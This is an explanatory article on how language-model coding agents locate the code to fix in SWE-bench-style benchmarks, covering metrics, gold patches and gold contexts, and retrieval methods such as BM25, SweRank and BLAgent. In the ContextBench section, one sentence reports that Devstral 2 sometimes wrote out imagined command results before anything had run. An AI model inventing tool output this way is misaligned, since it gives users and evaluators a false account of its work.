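# Fault localization by language-model coding agents on issue-resolution benchmarks

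## From an issue report to the code that must change

Fault localization means finding the files, functions or lines of a program that must change to fix a fault. Software engineers have automated parts of it for decades, mostly by comparing the code that runs in passing tests with the code that runs in failing ones. A language model instead receives a bug report in plain English and a whole repository, and has to find and fix the fault, usually with no failing test to start from. Papers on such systems also call locating the fault "issue localization", "code localization" or "bug localization".

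A system usually has to find the right code to fix an issue, but it can still fail after finding it. Researchers still disagree about whether most failures come from locating the code or from repairing it, and the answer seems to depend on the model, the software around it and the benchmark.

### What a benchmark task contains

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and benchmarks derived from it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or request) with the pull request in which the project's developers resolved it. The system under test gets the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from before the pull request, but not the developers' own change (the gold patch) or the tests used to judge its answer.

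Those hidden tests come in two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check that the reported fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they catch an answer that breaks something else. A task counts as resolved only if both kinds pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. Claude 2, the best model in the original evaluation, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

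This procedure doesn't check where the system made its edit, so a patch to an unexpected file succeeds if the tests pass. Studies of localization therefore need a separate reference, the gold locations, which are the files, functions or lines that the developers edited in the gold patch.

Several later benchmarks keep the same format. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 Python tasks, meant for cheaper runs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from the same 12 Python repositories as the original. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made it because the original had overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and environments that were hard to set up (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. SWE-bench Live adds newer issues over time. It covered only Python until *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues,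 2026) added 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories in C/C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript and Rust. SWE-bench Multilingual, an earlier set, has 300 tasks from 41 repositories in languages other than Python.

The way these tasks are selected limits what they can measure. Li and colleagues, for example, keep a candidate only if some test fails, or does not run, before the pull request and passes after it. A set built this way excludes bugs that the developers fixed without writing a test.

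### Agents, scaffolds and trajectories

A language model only produces text, so a coding agent runs the model in a loop with software that carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format to search for a string, open a file, edit some lines or run a command. The software returns the result to the model, and the next turn begins. *NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn as reasoning, an action and an observation, all of which are added to the input for the next turn. The loop ends when the model stops it or reaches a limit on steps or text.

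The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the instructions and the agent loop. The same model can behave differently in two scaffolds, such as the well-known SWE-agent and OpenHands. Some systems give the model much less freedom by using a fixed workflow, in which the designers decide the stages and their order in advance and the model only completes each stage.

A trajectory records every action an agent takes in one run and what the environment returns, so researchers can use it to study how a run failed as well as whether it did. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 Verified tasks and labelled each step by type. Browsing a file, reading a chosen range of lines and searching for a string all count as locating. Other labels cover patching, validation and environment setup.

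### A worked example: django-15863

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its page templates contain placeholders for values, and template filters control how those values look. The filter `floatformat` rounds a number to a chosen number of decimal places. The SWE-bench Verified task django-15863 is named after Django's pull request 15863, which fixed a fault in that filter.

Zíma (2022) reported the issue in *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers*. The report includes a short program that stores 42.12345678901234567890 as a `Decimal`, Python's type for exact decimal numbers, and uses `floatformat` to display it to 20 decimal places. The program prints 42.12345678901234400000, in which only the first 14 decimals are right. Zíma attributes the error to the filter converting `Decimal` values to floats, Python's ordinary binary numbers, which hold only about 16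 significant digits.

This report contains several useful clues for a localizer. "floatformat" is the name of the function at fault, so a plain text search finds its definition in `django/template/defaultfilters.py`. The same search also finds the filter's test file, which a localizer has to set aside. "Template filter" matches the `template` directory, and the remark about conversion to `Decimal` points to particular statements inside the function. If the reporter had written only that long numbers lose their last digits on the page, the report would have contained none of these clues.

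The gold patch changes one line. The repaired code appears in Debian's *defaultfilters.py*, a copy of the file from Django 5.2.6. The function converts the incoming value to text with `str(text)` and builds a `Decimal` from it. If this fails, it falls back on `Decimal(str(float(text)))`, which loses digits by passing the value through a float. Before the patch, the first step almost certainly called `repr` instead of `str`. For a `Decimal`, `repr` includes the name of the type, as in `Decimal('42.1')`. Python cannot read this text as a number, so every `Decimal` went through the fallback. `str` returns only the number, so the first conversion succeeds.

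Even so, three of the 19 agents failed this task. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs in the SWE-agent scaffold, one with Claude 4 Sonnet and one with the much older GPT-4. The runs took 37 and 36 actions respectively. The Sonnet agent browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. The GPT-4 agent also found the correct file but failed to repair it. It edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's test suite.

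### Files, functions and lines

Researchers ask for a location at different levels of detail. For django-15863, the gold file is `defaultfilters.py`, the gold function is `floatformat`, and the gold line is the one that turns the value into text. Fang and colleagues define a location as a file and a function or class method in it, which does not include lines.

Each level is harder than the one above it, partly because a correct line must lie in a correct function, which must lie in a correct file. An agent that picks the wrong file will therefore get the function and line wrong too, and even after picking the right file it still has most of the search left to do. In version 5.2.6, `defaultfilters.py` has 991 lines and dozens of filters. `floatformat` takes up about 125 of those lines, a third of them documentation, and the fix changes one line.

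The evidence also changes as the search narrows from files to statements. Bug reports tend to use words from file and function names but seldom describe individual statements, so word matching becomes less useful just as the number of candidates grows. The agent then has to work out what the code does. Fang and colleagues describe this as a tension between breadth and depth, because the search has to cover enough of the repository to find the promising files and also follow a function to its callers and the functions it calls.

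The correct location is less definite at the level of lines. Two programmers may repair the same function by changing different statements. If a patch only inserts new lines, the snapshot contains no faulty line to identify. The same problem arises at the function level when a patch adds a whole new function.

### Symptom, cause and edit site

"Where the bug is" can mean where the symptom appears, where the cause lies, or where the developers made their edit. In django-15863, the wrong digits appear in the rendered page, after `floatformat` has finished, but the cause is the conversion near the start of that function, which is also the line the developers edited.

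The symptom can be much further from the code that must change. In another Verified task, matplotlib-23476, a plotting library doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it on a high-density screen, from 200 to 400 to 800 dots per inch. The user notices this after reloading, but Mehtiyev and Assunção explain that the cause is in the method that prepares the figure for saving, which stores the doubled value instead of the original.

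The code that causes a failure can also differ from the code that must be edited, as a later bug in `floatformat` shows. In *floatformat() crashes on "0.00"*, Felisiak (2023) traced a new crash to the commit that had fixed the lost digits a few months before. Another report, Django's *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*, describes a similar failure and explains the arithmetic. Python raises the error at the line that rounds the number, because that line receives a precision of 0 and the minimum is 1. The 0 comes from a sum a few lines earlier, where the function adds the two requested decimals, a count of −3 and a constant 1. The reporter searched the project's history and found that the crash began with the earlier one-line repair, which is higher up in the same function.

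Any of these three places could arguably be called the location of the fault, and programmers did choose different repairs. In *ic-20230222T1222-django-floatformat.diff*, Issaris proposed rewriting the sum, setting a minimum precision of 1 and treating zero as a special case. Django 5.2.6 keeps the old sum and only raises the minimum for its result. The two repairs change the same function, but only some of the lines they change are the same.

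Fang and colleagues note that benchmarks usually treat the edited locations as the truth and leave out other code that may be relevant to the issue. This convention makes scoring possible without human judgment, and it does little harm for a one-line fix like that of django-15863. It also means an agent can identify a real cause, or a place where a different fix would work, and still get no credit. The gold patch of django-15863 later caused crashes of its own, so the developers' edit is better understood as one reference answer than as the only correct one.

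### What a localizer has to go on

A localizer has four sources of evidence, and the first is the issue text. Research on bug reports, which Mehtiyev and Assunção use to choose what to measure in an issue, has found that steps to reproduce the fault, code examples and stack traces help most in getting a bug resolved. A stack trace lists the function calls in progress at the moment of a crash, with files and line numbers, so it precisely locates the symptom but not necessarily the fault. Zíma's report has no stack trace because nothing crashed, but it has a code example and a diagnosis. A localizer that relies on the diagnosis can go almost straight to the line that must change.

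The second source is the repository's structure, which includes directory names, which files import which, and which functions call which. A program can extract this without running the code. For django-15863, the structure confirms that `floatformat` belongs to the template system. It also adds another possible location of the fault, because `floatformat` passes its result to `number_format`, in another part of Django, and a fault there could also produce wrong digits.

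To rule out `number_format`, the agent has to read code. Reading `floatformat` from the top shows that one code path converts the value to a float well before `number_format` is called, which explains why the digits go wrong where they do. But every file the agent opens takes up room in the model's input for the rest of the run, and Fang and colleagues argue that this accumulation leaves less room for reasoning when the agent has to decide.

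The fourth source is test execution. An agent cannot use the fail-to-pass tests, but it can run the tests already in the repository and write a reproduction test that triggers the reported fault. Zíma's program is nearly such a test already. Running it confirms the symptom, and printing the value just after the conversion would show that the digits are already missing, which would rule out everything later in the function. Classical fault localization relies almost entirely on this kind of evidence and needs at least one failing test, which an agent starting from an issue usually has to write itself.

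## How localization is scored

Researchers score a localizer by comparing its predicted locations with the gold locations, whatever evidence it relied on. They use several metrics, and a prediction that is perfect under one can score zero under another.

### The metrics on one example

Suppose a gold patch edits two files, A and B, and a localizer returns five files in order of confidence: A, C, B, D, E. The first file is right and both gold files are in the top three, but three of the five files are wrong.

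Some metrics depend on the order of the list:

- Hit@k is 1 if at least one gold file is among the first k files, and 0 otherwise.
- Recall@k is the share of the gold files that appear among the first k.
- Acc@k, in its strict form, is 1 only if all the gold files are among the first k.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first gold file. Its average over all tasks is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

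Others ignore the order and treat the whole answer as a set:

- Precision is the share of the predicted files that are gold, and recall is the share of the gold files that the answer contains.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.
- Exact match is 1 only if the predicted set and the gold set are identical.

| Metric | Calculation for A, C, B, D, E | Score |
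|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | A is a gold file | 1 |
| Recall@1 | 1 of 2 gold files | 0.5 |
| Acc@1 | B is missing | 0 |
| Recall@3 | 2 of 2 gold files | 1 |
| Acc@3 | A and B are both present | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | First gold file is in position 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 2 of 5 predicted files | 0.4 |
| Recall | 2 of 2 gold files | 1 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 | 0.57 |
| Exact match | C, D and E are extra | 0 |

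So this prediction is right under Hit@1 but wrong under Acc@1 and exact match. Moving C to the front would cut Hit@1 to 0 and the reciprocal rank to 0.5, but not change F1. Deleting D and E would raise F1 to 0.8 and leave the ranking scores unchanged.

Scores also depend on the number of gold files per task, because having more of them makes it easier to find one but harder to find them all. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, tested the same models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with an average of 1.24 gold files per task, and on 500 tasks from other repositories, with an average of 2.27. Their best model had a higher Hit@3 on the second set (84% against 78%) but a lower exact match (43% against 57%).

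Researchers also have to decide how to count runs that crash or time out. Al Awad and Ivanov score these runs as zero, which gives a lower average than leaving them out. They also count a predicted path that doesn't exist as a wrong file.

### The same name for different rules

*LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that searches a graph of the repository, and uses the strict Acc@k. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) presents another localization agent and reports "accuracy@1", which it defines as the share of tasks whose top-ranked file is a gold file. This is the same metric as Hit@1, although *SHERLOC* cites *LocAgent* among the papers it follows. The example prediction scores 0 under *LocAgent*'s rule and 1 under *SHERLOC*'s.

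At the file level, Hit@1, Recall@1 and strict Acc@1 are equal on SWE-bench Lite because every gold patch edits a single file. On Verified, 71 of the 500 tasks need changes to two or more files, so no system can exceed 85.8% on strict Acc@1. SHERLOC's Hit@1 on Verified is 88.4%, which is above that limit.

SHERLOC's results are also ambiguous, though less obviously. Tamoyan and colleagues report 81.27% on Verified as the system's recall@1, the share of gold files that the top-ranked file recovers. In their full results, they report the same number as plain recall, which they define over all the predicted files. The two would normally be equal only if the files after the first included no more gold files.

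Scoring rules also vary below the file level. Chen and colleagues count a "module" as found if the system names any function in the class that the gold patch changes, which is much looser than their rule for files and functions. They also drop 26 of the 300 Lite tasks because the gold patch changes no existing function. Their percentages are therefore out of 274 tasks and not directly comparable with percentages out of all 300.

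Tamoyan and colleagues keep those 26 tasks by scoring ranges of lines instead of functions. Their coverage recall is the share of edited chunks that lie entirely inside a predicted range, and their precision is the share of predicted ranges that contain at least one edited chunk. A range covering a whole file would score well on both, so they add a third measure, tightness, which divides the size of the edited chunk by the size of the range around it. The configuration with 81.27% recall for files had a coverage recall of only 41.28%.

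Even with agreed definitions, two metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Fang and colleagues ran two agents, LocAgent and OrcaLoca, with the same model on Lite. LocAgent scored higher on file-level Acc@5 (83.1% against 70.7%) but much lower on F1 (31.0% against 57.6%). A likely reason is list length, since a five-file answer to a one-file fix can't score above 33% on F1 even if it includes the right file.

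### Explicit and implicit localization

All these metrics need a set of predicted files. Localization is explicit when the system returns this set, as LocAgent and SHERLOC do. An ordinary coding agent returns only a patch, so its localization is implicit, and researchers have to infer it from the files the patch edits or the agent opened.

An explicit list leaves out whatever the agent found but did not name. Tamoyan and colleagues examined the 55 Verified tasks on which SHERLOC had a recall@1 of zero. In 22 of them, the model had explored the right part of the repository, and had often opened the gold file, before naming a different one. These tasks score the same as they would if the model had never come near the file. An agent told to produce an explicit list may also search more carefully than the same model would if its task were to write a patch.

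Edited files are easy to collect, since researchers can read them off any stored patch. But a patch doesn't rank its files, so Hit@k for small k and MRR don't apply. Scoring edited files also mixes finding the code with deciding how to repair it. An agent may read files A and B, understand that both are involved, and wrongly decide that changing A is enough. Its recall is then 0.5, although the mistake was arguably one of repair. An agent that gives up without a patch gets no credit for anything it found. A reproduction script left in the patch counts as a wrong file unless the researchers filter it out.

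Opened files show what the agent reached, but not what it recognized as relevant. If an agent opens all five files in the example and edits only A, recall is 1 and precision is 0.4 for opened files, while recall is 0.5 and precision is 1 for edited files. An agent could get perfect recall by opening every file in the repository, so recall of opened files means little without precision. A log of opened files can also miss code that the agent read in search results.

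### The gold patch as ground truth

Both kinds of localization normally use the gold patch as the answer. Al Awad and Ivanov describe their gold files as a "historical resolution footprint" rather than the minimal set of files that caused the problem. Developers often change tests, configuration or supporting code in the same commit as a fix, and to score an exact match, a localizer must predict all of these files that the benchmark keeps. Al Awad and Ivanov therefore ignore text files such as documentation. They also exclude tasks whose gold patch adds or removes files, because a localizer can't point to a file that doesn't exist yet.

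A correct fix may also lie outside the code the developers changed. The two repairs of the later `floatformat` crash, for example, would get the same function-level score but different line-level scores. A correct fix can count as a miss even at the file level. If a function in one file passes a bad value to a function in another, a programmer can correct the value in the first file or handle it in the second, but only the developers' choice counts as gold.

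Many departures from the gold patch are mistakes, though. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the code that agents read, describes an OpenHands run on a Django task about ignored time-zone settings. The agent searched for an SQL function that only MySQL uses and repaired only the MySQL code, although the same fault affected the SQLite and Oracle code and the agent had reproduced it in SQLite. Hit@1 would count the MySQL file as a success, while recall and strict Acc@k would show that the localization was incomplete.

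The gold patch also leaves out code that a programmer must read but not edit. In a task from Requests, a Python library for web requests, setting a header to `None` should remove it, but the library sends the text "None" instead. The gold patch filters out the `None` values after the library has merged its settings. An agent using the scaffold Prometheus edited the same file, so its localization was perfect when judged by edited files. But its patch passed the values to a dictionary class in a form that the constructor didn't accept, which broke 26 tests. The agent had read two of the class's methods but not its constructor.

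Fang and colleagues call such code "support locations". In their tests, a repair agent resolved 52.6% of issues when given only the gold locations and 57.2% when also given the support locations. They argue that benchmarks should include support locations in the correct answer.

### ContextBench and gold contexts

*CONTEXTBENCH* scores localization against gold contexts, the code regions that human annotators judged necessary to resolve an issue, whether or not the gold patch edits them. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories in eight languages. The researchers pooled 4,497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two multilingual benchmarks, removed duplicates, and then favoured tasks that few agents had solved and whose patches touched many or widely scattered files. The resulting set is therefore harder than the benchmarks it draws on.

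For each task, an annotator started from the gold patch and traced the functions and classes it uses, the inheritance between classes and the flow of data. The annotator was asked to record enough code to resolve the issue and as little else as possible. Annotation took about 40 minutes per issue on average. The researchers gave GPT-5 only the recorded code and let it attempt the repair five times. If at least one patch passed the hidden tests, they accepted the code as sufficient, and a second annotator removed anything redundant. If none passed, two more annotators tried in turn, and all three then agreed on a final version.

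The resulting contexts average about four files and 460 lines per task. The check with GPT-5 is useful but not conclusive, because the model may have been trained on these public repositories and may reproduce code missing from the context. For tasks where every attempt failed, only the annotators' agreement supports the context.

Gold contexts still depend on the gold patch, because the annotators started from it. To test this, the researchers took 82 tasks with alternative patches that pass the tests and traced a context for each patch. The overlap between contexts, measured as the code they share divided by all the code in either, averaged 95%. But these patches were semantically equivalent, so they were the least likely to need different code. The test doesn't cover fixes made in another part of the program.

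The benchmark measures recall, precision and F1 at three levels: files, blocks (such as functions and classes) and lines. It applies them to a final context that the agent must declare just before it submits its patch, by listing the code it used. Three further measures follow the search as it happens:

- Efficiency is the recall of everything read so far, averaged over the steps of the search. If an agent reads C, then A, then B, its recall after each step is 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.5. Reading A, B and then C would give 0.83.
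- Redundancy is the average share of the code read at each step that the agent had already read.
- Usage drop is the share of the gold code the agent saw but left out of its final context. If it reads A and B and declares only A, the drop is 0.5.

The researchers ran four models from 2025 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that relies on shell commands, and then ran GPT-5 in four other, more elaborate scaffolds. All results below are percentages on a subset of 500 tasks.

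| Scaffold | Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 66.0 | 69.3 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 75.2 | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 |
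| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 71.7 | 33.6 | 58.4 | 19.5 | 51.2 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 72.6 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 73.3 | 40.0 | 47.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Agentless | GPT-5 | 60.9 | 35.2 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 45.2 |

*CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that models consistently favour recall over precision. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for blocks and lines, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 had higher precision than recall at every level. GPT-5 averaged about 6 reading steps of 119 lines each, while Devstral 2 averaged about 22 steps of 12 lines. Devstral 2's figures need some caution because it sometimes wrote out a whole solution, including imagined command results, before the scaffold had run anything.

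The paper's other main conclusion is that elaborate scaffolds add little. The minimal scaffold had the best file-level F1, at 63.4% against 54.4% for the next best. But Prometheus, SWE-agent and OpenHands all found more of the gold files and resolved slightly more tasks (at most 20 more). Their low precision didn't obviously hurt them. Across the table, the resolve rate correlates much more closely with file recall than with precision. With only eight results, this doesn't show that recall is the cause, since a stronger model is probably better at both finding and repairing code.

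The usage drop was 18% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 43% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. The researchers interpret this to mean that agents find the right code and then fail to use it, and suggest that this explains Gemini and Devstral's low resolve rates. However, the measure depends on the code an agent declares, which may differ from the code it used. Gemini and Devstral also had the most precise final contexts, so part of their drop may come from writing shorter lists.

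### Choosing a metric for a use

The best metric depends on how the prediction is used. Al Awad and Ivanov distinguish a "soft handoff", in which a repair model receives a ranked list of files but can still open others, from a "hard gate", in which it can read only the listed files.

In a soft handoff, a wrong file adds some reading time, and a missing file can still turn up later. The ranked list should have a good starting point near the top, so Hit@k with a small k and MRR are suitable, along with Recall@k if fixes often span several files. The choice of metric can change which model looks better. On the Verified tasks, Al Awad and Ivanov found that Qwen3-Coder-30B scored higher than Qwen3-30B on Hit@3 (73% vs. 69%) but lower on exact match (44% vs. 56%).

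For a hard gate, they recommend F1 and exact match, because the model can never open a file the gate leaves out, and extra files fill up its input. But F1 weights these two errors too equally for this purpose. In the worked example, a gate that admits all five files leaves both gold files readable and has an F1 of 0.57. A gate that admits only A makes the developers' fix impossible but has a higher F1, 0.67. Strict Acc@k, with k set to the number of files the gate admits, would rank these two gates correctly, and precision can then rank the gates that admit all the gold files.

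Gold contexts are also a better reference than the gold patch for scoring a hard gate, because the repair model has to read more code than it edits. In the Requests task, a gate that admitted only the edited file would get an exact match against the gold patch but would exclude the constructor that the failed agent needed to read.

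## Ranking files by their similarity to the issue

The simplest way to produce a ranked list of locations is to treat localization as a search problem, with the issue as the query and the repository as the collection to search. The average task in *SWE-bench* pairs a 195-word issue with 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. A search system narrows this down in four steps:

1. It cuts the repository into units, such as files, functions or chunks of a few dozen lines.
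2. It builds an index, which stores either the words in each unit or a list of numbers that represents the unit's meaning.
3. It processes the issue in the same way and scores every unit against it.
4. It sorts the units by score. If the units are smaller than files, each file usually takes the score of its best unit, because an average would bury one strong match in a long file.

### Matching words with BM25

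BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores a file by the query words it contains. For each query word, it multiplies a weight for the word's rarity by a factor for how often the word occurs in the file, and then adds up the results:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / M))

- f is the number of times the word occurs in the file.
- L is the length of the file in words, and M is the average length of all files.
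- k controls how quickly repetition stops counting. The factor after IDF can never exceed k + 1, however often the word occurs.
- b, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula discounts long files, which contain more words of every kind.
- IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the rarity weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of files and n is the number that contain the word.

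Take an invented repository of 1,000 files with an average length of 400 words, and a query of two words, "floatformat" and "decimal". Four files contain "floatformat", so its IDF is 5.4. A hundred contain "decimal", so its IDF is only 2.3. With the common settings k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, three of the files score as follows:

| File | Length | "floatformat" | "decimal" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
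| Filter code | 1,200 | 3 times | 10 times | 5.9 + 3.9 = 9.8 |
| Number utilities | 400 | 0 times | 20 times | 0 + 4.8 = 4.8 |
| Tests for the filter | 400 | 30 times | 10 times | 11.4 + 4.5 = 15.9 |

Three uses of the rare word add more to a file's score than twenty uses of the common one, so the filter code ranks above the number utilities despite the penalty for its length. But the test file ranks first, because it is short and uses the function's name repeatedly. The fix belongs in the code under test, which BM25 cannot detect.

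### From BugLocator to the SWE-bench baseline

Researchers were ranking source files against bug reports long before language models could write patches. BugLocator, a well-known system presented by Zhou, Zhang and Lo in 2012, combined two scores. The first measured how closely the words of the report matched those of each file, and favoured longer files on the grounds that they tend to contain more bugs. The second was higher for files that developers had changed to resolve similar reports. The newer retrievers described below use only the issue and the current code.

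The original *SWE-bench* evaluation in 2023 used BM25 to choose which files to show the model. It added files in rank order until they filled a fixed token limit, and the model had to write a patch from those files alone.

| Limit (tokens) | Average share of gold files included | Tasks with all gold files | Tasks with at least one | Claude 2 resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6% | 26.1% | 34.8% | 1.96% |
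| 27,000 | 44.4% | 39.8% | 51.3% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 51.1% | 45.9% | 58.4% | 1.22% |

With a 27,000-token limit, the model received no gold file in almost half the tasks. Raising the limit brought in more gold files, but the resolve rate fell, which the researchers attribute to models being poor at finding the relevant code in a long input. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both retrievers and models have improved a great deal.

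### Matching meaning with embeddings

BM25 can't connect the phrase "loses digits" in an issue with a function that contains only the word "precision". Dense retrieval is meant to solve this with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with related meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, so the system ranks code by the angle between its vector and the issue's. *SWE-bench* rejected this approach because issues and files were long and searching code with ordinary language was unusual. Later researchers addressed the second problem by training embedding models on issues.

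For *SweRank*, Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 67,341 pull requests from 3,387 Python repositories, none of them in SWE-bench. Each pull request resolved an issue and changed a test file. The team treated every function the pull request modified as a correct answer for that issue, and unmodified functions from the same repository as wrong answers. They chose the 15 wrong functions most similar to the issue, known as hard negatives, because a model learns little from rejecting obviously irrelevant code.

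During training, the model computes a similarity s between the issue and each function, and the training process reduces this loss:

loss = −ln(exp(s of the correct function) / sum of exp(s) over all the functions compared)

Suppose the correct function has a similarity of 3 and two wrong ones have 2 and 1. The fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training lowers the first wrong function's similarity from 2 to 0, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The sum also includes the correct functions for other issues in the same training batch, which serve as extra wrong answers.

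Many issues are too vague for this to work, so Reddy and colleagues kept a training pair only if an existing embedding model already ranked the correct function among the top 20 in its repository. Without this filter, training made the retriever worse. However, the filter also removes the issues that look least like the code that fixes them, which are the ones where a retriever most needs to improve.

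### Reranking with a language model

An embedding model is fast because it processes the issue and the code separately. The code vectors can be computed in advance, so each new issue requires computing only one more vector. A reranker compares the two texts directly, which the embedding model never does, but it takes more compute per function, so it is run only on the functions that the embedding model ranks highest.

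The reranker in *SweRank* is a language model that receives the issue and a numbered list of functions and writes the numbers in order of relevance. Normally, training such a model requires a full correct ordering. Reddy and colleagues knew only which function was correct, so they trained the model to produce that function's number first and ignored the rest of the order.

They tested the system on the same 274 Lite tasks as *LocAgent*, using the strict Acc@k.

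| System | File Acc@1 | Function Acc@10 | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.7% | 36.9% | – |
| CodeRankEmbed, a general code retriever | 52.6% | 58.8% | – |
| The same model trained on issues | 66.4% | 74.5% | – |
| Larger retriever trained on issues | 72.6% | 82.1% | – |
| Larger retriever + trained 32B reranker | 83.2% | 88.7% | $0.015 |
| Larger retriever + GPT-4.1 as reranker | 82.1% | 88.0% | $0.16 |
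| LocAgent with Claude 3.5 | 77.7% | 77.4% | $0.66 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because the models are the same size and differ only in training. The comparison with LocAgent is less clean because a ranker always fills ten places, while an agent may name only a few functions, so Acc@10 favours the ranker. File Acc@1 doesn't have this problem, and the full system led by 5.5 points on that measure. However, LocAgent ran on a model from 2024, and the costs exclude computing the code vectors, which the researchers treat as negligible.

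Accuracy is lower outside Python. *SweRank+* (Reddy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same kind of system on ten programming languages. The largest version reached a function Acc@10 of 89.8% on Lite and 81.2% on Verified, but 71.4% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 63.2% on SWE-PolyBench, another multi-language benchmark. Language may not be the only reason, since *SweRank+* also found that accuracy falls as more functions need changing.

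### BLAgent: better chunks, rewritten queries and a short list

*BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) builds a file retriever without training any model. It first parses the code and splits it at the boundaries of functions, classes and other complete blocks, so that no chunk begins in the middle of an expression. It then adds the file's path to the start of each chunk.

Next, a language model rewrites the issue as two queries. The structural query lists likely functions, modules and causes, while the behavioural query describes what the program does and what it should do instead. BLAgent searches with both and merges the results into a list of at most 15 files.

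A language model then ranks these files in two passes. In the first, it can open an outline of each file, containing class names, function signatures and documentation, and it gives each file a score from 0 to 10. In the second, it compares the top five files together, seeing full code only for the functions that the search matched. The model can't consider files outside the list of 15, which keeps the cost predictable.

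The results below are for all 300 Lite tasks, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Top-k here is the same as Hit@k.

| Configuration | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of plain text, original issue | 35.0% | 68.6% |
| Chunks cut at code boundaries | 36.3% | 70.3% |
| File path added to each chunk | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Structural query instead of the issue | 55.0% | 92.0% |
| Both queries, with scoring from outlines | 71.0% | 94.3% |
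| Second pass with code | 78.6% | 94.3% |

Splitting files into chunks more carefully made little difference by itself. Including the file path helped far more, probably because issues contain many module names and stack traces that resemble paths. For example, one Django issue mentions `django.contrib.admin.utils`, which matches `django/contrib/admin/utils.py` except for the separators and the file extension.

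*SweRank+* found no such benefit from rewriting. When GPT-5 wrote five extra queries per issue, Acc@10 fell slightly on three benchmarks, stayed the same on one and rose by 0.4 points on another. This is probably because SweRank+'s retriever was already trained on raw issues, while BLAgent uses a general-purpose embedding model. Reranking also removes much of the gain from rewriting. In BLAgent's tests, the two queries raised top-1 accuracy by only 2.5 points when a language model then scored the outlines.

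BLAgent cost about $0.0017 per issue with GPT-OSS-120B. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cost $0.09 per issue and had a top-1 accuracy of 86.7%. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran LocAgent on the same Claude model until they had spent a $300 budget. LocAgent completed 182 tasks at $1.65 each, with a top-1 accuracy of 82.4%. BLAgent's top-1 accuracy on those tasks was 90.6%.

The cost difference is convincing, but the accuracy difference may have little to do with localization. Only 158 of LocAgent's 182 runs produced a valid result. Its reported accuracies of 82.4% for the first file and 86.3% for the top three correspond to 150 and 157 of the 182 tasks. This suggests that LocAgent found the right file in nearly every run it completed, and that runs that timed out or used too many tokens counted as misses.

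### Where similarity misleads

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, BLAgent failed to put the gold file in its top ten on 14 of the 300 tasks. In all 14, the file was missing from the list of candidates, so reranking could not have helped. Al Mamun and Uddin sorted these failures by cause.

In seven of the 14 failures, the issue used words that pointed to a different module. One report about SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes inconsistent results from the `ceiling` function. The search returned `integers.py`, which has several rounding methods, but the fix was in `core/mul.py`, which handles multiplication. Ten of the failures were in SymPy, whose users report wrong mathematical results, while the faults often lie in low-level algebra code with abstract names. Django's file names are closer to the words its users write, and BLAgent missed 3.5% of Django tasks, compared with 13% for SymPy.

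In another five cases, the search found the file where the symptom appeared, but the fault was in code that the file imports or inherits from. The remaining two were feature requests, so there was no faulty code to find.

*SweRank+* describes a similar case from pylint, a Python code checker. The stack trace ends in `_regexp_validator`, where a regular expression fails to compile. But the fault is in `_regexp_csv_transformer`, which splits a comma-separated list of expressions before validation. Text similarity favours the first function because the report practically names it.

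When Al Mamun and Uddin extended the search to 50 files per query for the 12 failures that weren't feature requests, they found the gold file in eight of them. But the average list grew to about 63 files, which was too many for the reranker to handle efficiently.

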